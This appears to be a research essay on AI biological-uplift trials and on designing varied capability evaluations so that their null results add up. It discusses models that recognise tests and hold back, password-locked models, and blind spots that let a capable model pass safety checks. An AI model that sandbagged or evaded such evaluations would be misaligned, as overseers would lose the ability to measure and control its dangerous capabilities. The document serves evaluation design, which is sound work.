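*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a trial by the research institute RAND in which teams of researchers wrote attack plans for fictional scenarios. The main comparison had 12 teams of three. Eight teams could use one of two language models from the summer of 2023, and four had only the internet. Each person could spend up to 80 hours over seven weeks, and experts scored the plans for viability on a 9-point scale. The teams with AI scored 0.22 points lower on average, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.64). The published team scores imply a 95% confidence interval for the difference of about −1.2 to +0.8 points.

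OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a trial with 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. Half of each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet while answering written questions in a five-hour session. On a 10-point accuracy scale, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift". Walsh (2024) argued that OpenAI and RAND may both have overstated their results, and noted that RAND had tested only the ability to write a plan.

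Neither study found a statistically significant effect, but RAND's teams did slightly worse with AI, while both of OpenAI's groups did slightly better. OpenAI notes in a footnote that its difference would have been significant if the researchers had tested only total accuracy. Because they made many comparisons, they set a stricter threshold for each one to avoid false alarms.

That correction can hide a large effect. Suppose the researchers split a 5% error rate across all 50 combinations of measure, task and group, so that each comparison had to be significant at the 0.1% level. With 25 people on each side, they would miss a difference of 0.8 standard deviations, conventionally called large, about two-thirds of the time, compared with about 13% of the time without the correction. OpenAI warns that in tests of model risk, a false negative may do much more harm than a false positive. *Principles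 and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) nevertheless recommends a threshold of 0.5% for new causal claims. That threshold protects readers from exaggerated claims of benefit, but in a safety test it produces more null results unless the researchers also recruit more people.

### What changed in May 2025

Until early 2025, companies could use biology benchmarks to help rule out serious risk because their models did worse than experts. The models then overtook the experts. For example, METR (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

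Anthropic's trials also became less reassuring. In March 2025 the company reported that novices planned somewhat better with its model Claude, but even the best plan contained critical mistakes. In May it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, which has stricter protections, including filters for content related to biological weapons. Anthropic said it could no longer clearly rule out that a model needed this level, as it had for earlier models, though it had not concluded that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to require it.

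*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) attributes the decision partly to Anthropic's own uplift trials, which showed notable gains on tasks about acquiring a biological weapon. It also notes that some earlier uplift trials had only 8 to 10 participants. The positive result was therefore not conclusive either, but Anthropic no longer had null results like those behind its earlier assurances.

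### From written answers to the laboratory

A month later, 153 people with little laboratory experience began an eight-week trial run by the research organisation Active Site and reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly gave half of them access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety filters. The other half had only the internet. Participants worked without guidance on five laboratory tasks that stood in for the steps of producing a virus.

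The main outcome was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did, as did five of the 76 without it. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. AI might therefore have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it.

The AI group did better on other measures. More of its members succeeded at growing cells (69% against 55%), and it was ahead at 21 of the 22 monitored steps. After seeing the low completion rates, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

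*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory with ten employees who had never done laboratory work. Those with an AI reasoning model did not do significantly better than those with only the internet.

Computer-based trials have given clearer positive results. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and programming tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI answered about 17% correctly, compared with about 5% without it. That is about 3.4 times the success rate; the headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio. In a 2026 trial by Anthropic, 33 biologists with PhD-level training wrote protocols for dangerous scenarios. Those with AI scored 0.64 on average, compared with 0.37 without it, a statistically significant difference,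 though no plan was fully workable.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes the most recent null result, which came from a small trial before Beam's release. Novices had five hours to write a plan using either Beam or a rival model, Kimi K3, and their results with the two models did not differ significantly.

| Trial | Participants | Task | Models and elicitation | Result, with 95% interval where available |
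|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | 12 teams of three | Written plan, up to 80 hours each | Two models from 2023, which sometimes refused | −0.22 of 9 points (about −1.2 to +0.8) |
| OpenAI | 50 biologists with PhDs, 50 students | Written answers, five hours | GPT-4 without tools; version without refusals for the biologists | +0.88 and +0.25 of 10 points, not significant |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 laboratory novices | Laboratory work | One reasoning model | Not significant |
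| Hong and colleagues | 153 laboratory novices | Laboratory work, eight weeks | Leading models of mid-2025, no filters, four hours' training | Success ratio 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Questions and programming, up to 13 hours | Several leading models of 2025 | Odds ratio 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) |
| Anthropic's 2026 trial | 33 PhD-level biologists | Written protocols | Anthropic's models | 0.64 against 0.37, significant |
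| Reflection | A small group of novices | Written plan, five hours | Beam or Kimi K3 | Not significant |

### No effect, a small effect or a blind design

A null result in an uplift trial can mean that AI made no difference, that it helped too little for the trial to detect, or that the design would have hidden even a large effect.

In the Active Site trial, nine people completed the core tasks, four of them from the AI group. If AI made no difference, each of the nine was about equally likely to come from either group, and the chance that exactly four came from the AI group is 25%. That chance is 10.5% if AI doubled the odds of success and 4% if it tripled them. The result is therefore about 6 times as likely if AI had no effect as if it tripled the odds, but only 2.4 times as likely as if it doubled them. If AI multiplied the odds by 1.4, the ratio is only 1.3, which is almost no evidence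 against an effect of that size.

Hong and colleagues designed their trial to detect a rise in the success rate from 19% to 40%. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted a smaller rise, from 12% to 27%. But only about 6% of participants succeeded, which left too few successes to compare. Given the success rate observed without AI, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes that AI probably had no large effect, and that measuring the exact size of the effect would take a larger sample.

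A larger sample does not help if the design hides the effect. Mouton and colleagues say this could have happened in their own trial, because the participants might have lacked the expertise to imitate real attackers and the format might have prevented anyone from developing a realistic plan. One of their models also refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to the internet. None of the plans was good enough to carry out, so the trial shows little about whether AI would help a more capable team.

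Zhang and colleagues found a null result of this kind in their positive study. On one of the eight sets of tasks, participants without AI scored 0.58 and those with it scored 0.53. The researchers had given everyone the main scientific paper behind the task, so AI could not help by finding it. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions.

Reflection's trial had a more basic limitation. It compared two AI models with each other, so even a large sample could show only which one helped more, not how much either helped beyond what the internet already offers. Reflection still concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift, though it acknowledged that its sample was small and included a significant outlier.

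### What the null studies share

Five of the trials above produced null results. They differ in some ways, but several have the same weaknesses.

| | Mouton and colleagues | OpenAI | Romero-Severson and colleagues | Hong and colleagues | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model generation | 2023 | 2023 | Reasoning model | Mid-2025 | Late 2026 |
| Novices only | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Short duration | No, seven weeks | Yes, five hours | Yes, pilot | No, eight weeks | Yes, five hours |
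| Proxy task | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Written answers only | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Small sample for the question | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All five studies used proxy tasks, and all were too small to detect a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues avoided two common weaknesses by having participants do real laboratory work for eight weeks. But they recruited only novices, who may be poor at drawing out what a model can do. For example, 40% of the participants with AI never uploaded an image for it to examine. Zhang and colleagues measured this problem more directly and found that, on one molecular biology benchmark, AI models alone scored 0.49 while novices using AI scored 0.25.

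Some of the studies are also linked. Los Alamos National Laboratory announced that its work with OpenAI would build on an earlier written-task evaluation of GPT-4 and follow OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by AI companies, helped to fund the Active Site trial and had a representative on its advisory board. Hong and colleagues consulted their funders on some aspects of the design but gave them no authority over it. These links are a reason to expect similar assumptions about who the attackers are and which tasks represent their work, though they do not show bias.

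### How many tests is that?

The five null results come from trials of different models and tasks, so combining them requires first choosing a specific question, such as whether the models of mid-2025 could substantially raise a novice's chance of completing difficult laboratory work. If the trials were independent tests of the same question, and each missed half of capable models, together they would favour absence by a factor of 32. That would lower a 30% chance that AI gives substantial help to 1.3%.

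The Active Site trial provides nearly all the evidence on that question. The 2024 studies used models about two years older, so their failures are weak evidence about stronger successors. Reflection tested a newer model but did not compare it with the internet. The Los Alamos pilot addressed the question, but with only ten people. Suppose they were split evenly into two groups, those without AI had a 50% chance of success, and AI tripled the odds. A standard test at the 5% level would miss the effect about 94% of the time. A null result would then be only about 1.05 times as likely if AI had no effect as if it tripled the odds.

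The table below therefore uses only the nine completions in the Active Site trial. It also allows for a probability c that the trial's design hid an effect real attackers would get, perhaps because they would have more time or use AI more skilfully. In that case the results would look the same as if AI made no difference. If the evidence has a likelihood ratio of R when the design works, the overall ratio is 1 ÷ (c + (1 − c)/R), a version of the earlier blind-spot formula. The effective number is again how many independent tests would give the same ratio if each missed half of capable models.

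| Effect that would matter | Chance the design hides it (c) | Likelihood ratio | Effective number of tests | Chance the effect exists, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tripled odds of success | 0% | 6.1 | 2.6 | 7% |
| Tripled odds of success | 20% | 3.0 | 1.6 | 12% |
| Tripled odds of success | 50% | 1.7 | 0.8 | 20% |
| Doubled odds of success | 0% | 2.4 | 1.3 | 15% |
| Doubled odds of success | 20% | 1.9 | 0.9 | 19% |
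| Doubled odds of success | 50% | 1.4 | 0.5 | 23% |

The five null results are therefore worth between about 0.5 and 2.6 independent tests. Nobody has measured c, and the 20% and 50% are only illustrations. The highest figure assumes the trial's design did not hide any effect and only a tripling of the odds would matter. For a regulator worried about a doubling, the results are worth at most 1.3 tests.

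This is still useful evidence against a large effect. It suggests that access to mid-2025 models did not make untrained people several times more likely to finish hard laboratory work within eight weeks. According to METR's post, by one of the trial's senior authors, the result surprised most of the experts and led several people to lower their risk estimates somewhat. The trial also established how often novices succeed without AI, which researchers had disputed. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the result and each other's forecasts.

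The trial is much weaker evidence about people with more training, teams or longer projects, and it is also weak evidence about newer models. Four leading models came out while the trial was running, and the results appeared six months after it ended. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined participants' conversations with the AI and found that mid-2025 models made important mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. For models released in late 2026, the effective number of null results is probably closer to zero.

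### Are the barriers practical?

Some researchers think these null results reflect a real obstacle, because AI can supply information but laboratory work also takes equipment, materials and skills that people learn by practice. Both groups of *Active Site's* participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because people learn manual techniques better by watching them, and this is some evidence for that view. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, concludes that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical experiments. An earlier review co-written by Sara Hooker concluded that the models available then posed no immediate risk, though it also described the research as immature.

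OpenAI reached a similar view after its trial. Its researchers were surprised by how easily people could find dangerous material online. Since biological attacks are still rare, they thought access to laboratories and expertise was probably a greater obstacle than information. Mouton and colleagues cite a database that records 36 biological attacks, with a median death toll of zero, among 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years.

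The historical record of biological attacks is valuable because it does not depend on the design of any uplift trial. It supports a low starting estimate of how often such attacks succeed. But nearly all of it predates capable AI, so it cannot show how much AI would change that rate.

Rodriguez and colleagues challenge the evidence that practical skill was the main barrier in the Active Site trial. In one core task, participants first had to choose the right materials and method, which they could do entirely on a computer. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group were counted as having chosen the right materials, but only 12 went on to complete the task, so most of the failures seemed to come from the hands-on work. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the laboratory notebooks and found that only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. The success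 rate in the hands-on part could therefore have been as high as 41%, compared with 21% on the original count.

If all 60 people who started the task had received correct advice and succeeded at the same rate as those who chose correctly, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. It also covers only one of the three core tasks. Still, it suggests that better AI advice could remove part of what looked like a practical barrier.

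Others doubt that the barrier was ever so high. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) draw on their colleagues' roughly 60 years of combined laboratory experience to argue that biosecurity specialists risk relying too much on attackers' inexperience. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that models could guide motivated users. Both papers weaken the case for a lasting barrier, but neither measures uplift in a laboratory, so they don't show that the models of mid-2025 overcame it.

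### Where developers stand

Several of the largest developers no longer release a model without extra protection just because uplift is unproven. In July 2025, two months after Anthropic's decision, OpenAI took the precaution of treating its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. Bengio and colleagues describe this as a wider pattern among companies that released models in 2025.

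Anthropic now also has evidence from actual use. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes the company's September account of five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported dangerous work. Most of the null results come from novices, and a trial of novices could return a null result even if a model gave scientists substantial help.

In November 2026 Reflection was still citing a null result from a trial with novices as evidence on the risk of releasing its model. Reflection acknowledges that the trial did not test laboratory skill or whether the plans would work. It is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

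## How can tests be varied so that their failures add up?

Suppose that an evaluation team has time for twelve tests and has to divide them among test families, which are groups of tests with the same elicitation method, team, task design or model lineage. As in the earlier running example, each family has a 20% chance of a blind spot, and in a family without one, each test still misses a capable model 37.5% of the time. There is also a 2% chance that every family is blind at once, perhaps because the model fails any dangerous task that looks like a test. Apart from that 2%, the families miss independently. If the team runs k tests in each of f families, the probability that a capable model fails them all is

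0.02 + 0.98 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375ᵏ)ᶠ

As before, the likelihood ratio is 1 divided by this probability.

| Families | Tests in each | Likelihood ratio | Chance present, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 4.6 | 8.5% |
| 2 | 6 | 17 | 2.5% |
| 3 | 4 | 33 | 1.3% |
| 4 | 3 | 43 | 1.0% |
| 6 | 2 | 48 | 0.9% |
| 12 | 1 | 49 | 0.9% |

Every row uses twelve tests, but four families of three give about nine times as much evidence as one family of twelve. Running 100 tests in the single family would leave its ratio at 4.6. The 2% limits the ratio to 50 for any arrangement.

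Twelve families of one test look best in the table only because the table leaves out the work of setting up each family. Suppose that setting up a family takes as much work as running three tests, and that the team has time for 24 units of work. It could run two families of nine tests, with a ratio of 17, or six families of one test, with a ratio of 28. Four families of three tests are best, with a ratio of 43.

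These figures also assume that the families differ in every respect that could hide the capability.

### Change the likeliest cause of a miss first

Suppose that a family's 20% chance of blindness has two sources, a 15% chance that the elicitation leaves out something the model needs and a 5% chance that the tasks do not exercise the dangerous skill. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the two faults never occur together, that the team can run as many tests as it likes, and that the extra 2% does not apply.

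One family then has a ceiling of 5. Adding a second family with new tasks and the old scaffold raises the ceiling only to 6.5, because a fault in the scaffold would still affect both. A second family with the old tasks and a new scaffold raises it to 14, and one with new tasks and a new scaffold raises it to 25.

Evaluators rarely know these shares, but the evidence on elicitation suggests changing the scaffold first. Google's rerun of Meta's exploit tests, for example, drew out ability that 20 repeats of the original prompt had missed. A new scaffold also takes less work than new tasks, since evaluators can rerun the tasks they already have. Changing the team comes next, because people who build a second scaffold tend to carry over their assumptions from the first. New tasks come third, since long ones take months to write. Access to the model comes last, mainly because the developer controls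 it. This access includes permission to fine-tune the model, use a version that does not refuse requests, and read the model's reasoning.

This order is a judgement and should sometimes be reversed. Fine-tuning and inspection of the model's internals should come first if the model shows signs of evaluation awareness.

As teams get better at elicitation, the tasks are likely to become the main shared cause of misses. Software engineers saw a similar shift in the Project on Diverse Software, which Bishop reviews. Teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a simple reactor protection program. The programmers were experienced and the quality control was good. Testing the programs against each other revealed no design faults. All the faults came from gaps and ambiguities in the requirements, and two of these faults were present in two of the three programs.

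Later projects reduced such faults by managing the specification more carefully. When one team found a problem, a coordinator sent a correction to all the teams and checked that they had acted on it. In the first project to work this way, only two of the 93 faults were common faults from the specification, and the next project had none left after acceptance testing. AI evaluators could manage a published threat model the same way, so that when one organisation notices a missing route to harm, the others add tests for it.

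Evaluators can also vary their tests more freely than the software engineers can vary their programs. Bishop is unsure about the value of giving teams different specifications, because the resulting programs might not be equivalent and a voting system needs comparable outputs. Capability tests do not have to agree, since one genuine success shows that the model has the capability, so two organisations can work from quite different threat models.

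### Crowdsourced elicitation

One way to change the team is to let anybody enter. In *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, Petrov and Volkov (2025) describe two hacking contests in March 2025 at which their organisation, Palisade Research, hosted entries by AI agents. Contestants solved security puzzles, each hiding a string of text called a flag. The AI teams competed for $7,500 in prize money.

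The first contest had 20 puzzles and lasted 48 hours. Petrov and Volkov had set the difficulty so that one of Palisade's own agents would solve about half. That agent solved 14, while four of the seven AI agents solved 19 and another solved 18. The best agent finished in the top 5% of 403 teams. One of the agents that solved 19 had taken its makers about 500 hours to design, and another had taken one person 17 hours to build.

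The second contest had 62 puzzles and 8,129 human teams. The best AI agent, an outside entry called CAI, solved 20 puzzles (32%) and finished in the top 10%. Palisade's three agents solved five, three and two. About two-thirds of the puzzles required an agent to interact with external machines, and Petrov and Volkov explain that Palisade had not designed its software for that. If Palisade had been the only evaluator, the results from all three agents would have suggested that AI could solve at most 8% of the puzzles, even though the agents had different designs.

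Similarly, Bengio and colleagues write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that third parties have reportedly used scaffolding to reveal greater hacking ability in some models than pre-release tests had measured.

Contests have practical limits. Petrov and Volkov invited nine startups that build hacking agents and none accepted, although one uninvited startup entered. Capturing a flag is enough to show that an agent solved a hacking puzzle, but a contest to plan a biological attack would need expert graders and might teach the entrants something dangerous. Entrants may also copy their methods from the same public sources, so many could miss the same techniques. Petrov and Volkov therefore propose bounties to complement in-house work.

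### When separate work reduces shared misses

Separate teams can still fail together, as Knight and Leveson's 27 programs did. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When Does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, work out conditions under which separation is certain to help, at least on average. They extend the earlier theory of coincident failures to teams that are not fully isolated. Their central idea is the common influence, a circumstance that could have turned out differently and that affects both teams, such as a deadline or a shared set of test cases. For a given input x, the probability that both teams' programs fail is

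θA(x) × θB(x) + Cov(θA(x), θB(x))

where θA and θB are the two teams' chances of failing on x. In the first term each is an average over the ways the common influence could turn out. The covariance is positive if the influence tends to raise or lower both chances together. As before, x stands for a capable model and a failure for a null result.

Salako and Strigini prove that if two teams work in identical ways, replacing a common influence with a separate, independent one for each team never increases the average chance of joint failure. If the teams work differently, this still holds if the influence never raises one team's chance of failure while lowering the other's. They also prove that if two teams using method α would do as well together as two teams using method β, then one team using each method does at least as well as either pair. The earlier example of ordinary and unusual evaluation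 teams meets this condition, and the mixed pair did best.

Access time gives the simplest example of the first result. Suppose a developer gives evaluators either two or eight weeks with a model, with equal chance, and a team misses 60% of capable models after two weeks and 20% after eight. If two teams always get the same period, the chance that both miss a capable model is (0.36 + 0.04) ÷ 2, or 20%. If the developer sets each team's period independently, each team has a 40% chance of missing it, and the chance that both do is 0.4², or 16%.

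Giving both teams eight weeks would cut the figure to 4%, a much bigger reduction than separating their schedules would achieve. Salako and Strigini similarly point out that dropping a shared round of software testing removes something the teams have in common but can also leave both programs with more faults. The two researchers' results apply only when each team's own chances of failure stay the same.

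Isolating teams from each other is not always best. A manager can let two teams choose their own algorithms but forbid them to choose the same one, which may make their mistakes less alike than complete separation would. An evaluation organiser could tell the second team which scaffolds the first has tried and ask for something else. The second team might then pick up the first team's assumptions, though, and Salako and Strigini have no general rule for when communication between teams helps. Their results show which arrangements do better on average across many possible projects, but not by how much. Evaluators therefore have to measure how often the tests in a particular set miss the same capability.

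### Measuring shared misses with positive controls

Evaluators can run every test family on positive controls, models known to have the capability, and record which ones each family misses. Each family's miss rate is useful, but evaluators need to know how much the misses overlap to tell whether null results from different families add up.

Suppose that evaluators run three families on 40 controls, and that each family misses ten of them.

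| Pair of families | Controls that both miss | Likelihood ratio for two null results |
|---|---|---|
| Expected if independent | 2.5 | 16 |
| A and B | 7 | 5.7 |
| A and C | 2 | 20 |

B and C are equally good when judged separately. But an evaluator who already has a null result from A learns much more from C, because B mostly misses the same controls that A misses.

Forty controls still leave considerable uncertainty. If A and C both miss the same two of the 40, the 95% upper bound on their joint miss rate is 15%, so the likelihood ratio could be as low as 6.7. Evaluators should also run the tests on models that lack the capability, to measure how often each test gives a false success. Kaur considers this rate harder to estimate than the detection rate, but notes that an upper bound is enough for a cautious calculation.

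Some controls are older models in which a better scaffold later revealed a capability, as Project Naptime did with GPT-4 Turbo. Evaluators can also train a skill into a model, or hide one that it already has, as with the password-locked models. *The Elicitation Game* found that many elicitation methods got past a simple password lock on questions about weapons of mass destruction, so it also used a more robust lock.

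Testing elicitation on a planted capability can therefore make it look better than it is if the lock is easy to break, or worse if the lock is artificially tough.

Even natural controls are a biased sample. Evaluators know that a model has a capability because some method has already drawn it out, so the sample will contain too many models whose capability is easy to elicit. In the earlier example, ordinary teams miss 10% of one kind of capable model and 90% of another, and the two kinds are equally common. If nine in ten of the controls are the first kind, the measured miss rate will be 18%, while the true rate is 50%. The evaluators would then give one null result a likelihood ratio of 5.6 when the correct ratio is 2.

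Evaluation awareness is another source of error. Kaur points out that if the model under test behaves differently because it recognises the test, a detection rate measured on the control overstates how well the procedure works. The overlap table has the same weakness, because results from controls that never hold back can't be used to estimate how often all the families would miss a model that does hold back.

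### When more of the same beats variety

Philosophers call the general advice to vary one's evidence the variety-of-evidence thesis. Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, define it as the claim that, other things being equal, more diverse evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly. The thesis is often right, but it has exceptions.

Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, model an instrument that is reliable with probability r and then always reports the truth. An unreliable instrument reports in favour of the hypothesis with probability a, whatever the truth is, and does so afresh each time. They compare two favourable reports from one instrument with two from independent instruments. The single instrument gives stronger support if

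(1 − a)(1 − r) > ½

If an instrument seldom gives favourable reports when it is broken, a second favourable report from it is good evidence that it works, because a broken one would rarely give two in a row.

In a capability evaluation, a null result supports the hypothesis that the capability is absent. Suppose that an AI grader has a 30% chance of working, in which case it is always right, and that a broken grader accepts almost any answer, so it records a null result 10% of the time. Two null results from this grader are 44 times as likely if the capability is absent as if it is present. One null result from each of two such graders gives a ratio of only 28, so in this case repeating the test with the same grader provides stronger evidence than adding a second grader.

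Most faulty capability tests err toward null results, because a test that lacks a needed tool gives a null result almost every time. If a test has a 70% chance of working and a broken test gives a null result 95% of the time, two null results from the same test have a likelihood ratio of 3.6 in favor of the capability's absence. Null results from two independent tests have a ratio of 12, so varying the tests gives clearly stronger evidence.

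Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objected to treating a broken instrument's errors as random. An automated grader that accepts nonsense once will probably accept it again. If a broken grader always errs in the same direction, rerunning it adds no evidence. The first null result has a likelihood ratio of 5.3, and a second from the same grader leaves the ratio at 5.3, while a second from an independent grader raises it to 28. Treating the errors as systematic restores the variety-of-evidence thesis when fully independent sources are compared with fully dependent ones. For intermediate degrees of independence, Claveau found that more independence does not always mean more confirmation. Claveau and Grenier reported that these exceptions arose only when the sources were at least 82% likely to be unreliable.

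Claveau and Grenier then allowed tests to examine different consequences of a hypothesis, and found exceptions even when the sources were probably reliable. Their formulas apply to subtasks of a cyberattack. Suppose that a model fails each subtask 50% of the time if it lacks the capability and 10% of the time if it has it. Suppose also that the scaffold has a 70% chance of working and that, if it is broken, it is equally likely to record failure on every subtask or success on every subtask.

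| Second null result comes from | Likelihood ratio for both |
|---|---|
| Same scaffold, same subtask | 2.3 |
| Same scaffold, new subtask | 2.1 |
| New scaffold, same subtask | 4.0 |
| New scaffold, new subtask | 5.2 |

If the model fails a new subtask with the old scaffold, the evidence of absence gets slightly weaker. Even an incapable model passes half of these subtasks, so failures on two different ones make it more likely that the scaffold records a failure whatever the model does. New subtasks help once the scaffold has changed too, which is another reason to vary the elicitation before the tasks.

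*Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* uses a model in which reliable instruments make random errors and biased ones are not perfectly consistent. In that model the thesis still has exceptions, but over a considerably smaller range of cases. Claveau and Grenier conclude that the thesis is at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb". Evaluators can rely on it in most cases, because their broken tests usually return null results, but they should be more careful when a broken test would usually return a success.

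### Grading how independent a test is

To vary their tests, evaluators need a way to judge how different two tests are. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose one for audits of AI agents, in which the auditor may also be an AI system. They grade independence from 0 to 3 on three axes.

| Axis | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal: who controls the auditor | The agent or its operators review their own work | Another team in the same organisation | A separate organisation that the audited company pays | A regulator or other third party appoints and pays the auditor |
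| Substrate: what technology the auditor shares with the agent | Same model family, prompts and tools | Different model version, but some shared tools, safeguards or hosting | Different model family, vendor and tools | No shared AI component, or a fixed check that anyone can reproduce |
| Evidence: who could alter the records | The agent itself | The company that runs the agent or hosts its logs | Nobody, once an outside witness holds a fingerprint of the signed records | Nobody, even beforehand, because secure hardware produced them |

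The audit's overall grade is its lowest score on any axis. If nobody discloses which models and tools the two sides use, the substrate score cannot exceed 1. A capability test by an outside organisation that the developer pays, with AI graders from a different company, would score 2 on each of the first two axes. If the only transcripts were on the developer's servers, its evidence score, and therefore its overall grade, would be 1.

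Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate how often different audits would catch and report a fault that the agent had missed. Each figure is for whichever of four kinds of fault that audit handles worst. An outside firm that uses the agent's own model family and tamper-evident records would catch 8.9%. An internal team that uses different technology and records from secure hardware would catch 51.6%, although its members work for the company. Under a more cautious assumption about the technology, the internal team's figure drops to 30.6%.

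They chose the inputs to these calculations themselves, so the sizes are only illustrations. The ranking still challenges the common idea that an outside evaluator is automatically independent. The calculations also show a weakness in the grades. The internal team falls short of the minimum they suggest for high-risk systems, a 2 on every axis, yet in the main calculation it outperforms an audit that exactly meets it, which catches 45.8%. They therefore call the minimums placeholders and want auditors to publish all three scores.

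### Lowering the last 2%

In the twelve-test example, four families already give a likelihood ratio of 43 out of a possible 50. Raising it much further requires reducing the 2% chance that none of the families can detect the capability.

That 2% can have several causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others. Suppose half of it is the chance that the model holds back on every test, and half is the chance that evaluators everywhere have overlooked a route to harm or a technique that attackers will find. If the evaluators have good examples of the dangerous task, fine-tuning on them might expose 90% of the models that hold back. That would cut the total from 2% to 1.1% and, if fine-tuning never raises a false alarm, raise the ceiling to 91.

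Inspecting the model's internals targets the same half. If it exposed half of the models that fine-tuning missed, the ceiling would rise only from 91 to 95, because the chance of an overlooked route would still be 1%.

Evidence that the model lacks a prerequisite skill can address both halves. If every practical version of an attack requires the model to carry out a plan over several days, and the model cannot do that even in ordinary work, an overlooked version of the attack is less of a worry. Deliberate failure is also less likely in ordinary work, because the developer has trained the model to do it well. If this evidence halved the remaining chance of a miss, the ceiling would be about 190. The argument fails if a person or another program can supply the missing skill, or if some version of the attack doesn't need it, so evaluators have to rule out both.

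Developers can also leave a safety margin by setting the threshold for concern well below the level they consider dangerous. Then a blind spot in the tests matters only if it hides more ability than the margin covers. In the rerun of Meta's exploit tests, better tools raised GPT-4 Turbo's best score fivefold, so a twofold margin would have been too narrow. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) recommends safety margins because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly.

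To measure how far a model falls short of a dangerous capability, evaluators need easier versions of the tasks, on which the model sometimes succeeds, and evidence that scores on these versions rise well before the full capability appears.

### What to report

Readers can combine null results only if evaluators publish the right numbers. Kaur proposes a reporting template that a developer would fill in for each model and category of harm before using the result in a safety case. The table shows the template's main fields, with invented entries for a hacking test of 100 attempts.

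| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Harm and threat model | A lone criminal takes over a company server |
| Elicitation procedure | One agent scaffold with a debugger and Python |
| Unit of trial, number and successes | Attempts; 100, ten at each of ten tasks; none succeeded |
| Intraclass correlation | 0.5, from an earlier model that sometimes succeeded |
| Effective sample size | 18 |
| 95% upper bound on success rate | 3% if attempts are independent; 10% allowing for clustering |
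| Detection rate on positive controls | 32 of 40, or 80% |
| False-success rate on models without the capability | 1 of 50, or 2% |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.98 ÷ 0.20 = 4.9 |
| Likelihood ratio required | 43, if an unsafe release costs 100 times as much as a delay and the starting chance is 30% |
| Claim that the result supports | The chance that the capability is present falls from 30% to 8%, which is too high for release on this evidence alone |

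Kaur also asks developers to report the smallest effect the test was designed to detect, chosen in advance, and the results on reworded prompts and new kinds of attack. If the harm may be too rare for any affordable test to detect, the developer should say so and name the other evidence it relies on. Kaur recommends publishing the harm categories and decision rules before testing, so nobody can adjust them to fit the results.

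The template describes one test at a time, and Kaur leaves combining evidence to work on safety cases. Readers could combine null results more easily if the template also included the number of controls that both families in each pair missed, and a list of the scaffolds, tasks, graders and staff that the families share.

Ghanem and Al-Bander also suggest stating what each record covers. In measurements they cite, a company excluded 82 web addresses because its tool might not have read the whole page. For 74 of them, the reading had stopped at exactly the tool's size limit. Even perfectly secure records of those readings would have been incomplete. An evaluator whose transcripts stop at a token limit has the same problem, and should report how many attempts ran to the end.

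### What the rules require in 2026

The main legal requirements concern frontier safety frameworks, the documents in which AI companies explain how they identify and manage catastrophic risks. Under the EU AI Act, developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks can show compliance by signing the Code of Practice. According to Stelling and colleagues, signatories must give the EU AI Office a framework that meets specified risk-management criteria. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks, which must also cover models they use only internally. Developers can be fined up to $1 million each time they violate their own framework, although what counts as a violation is still unclear.

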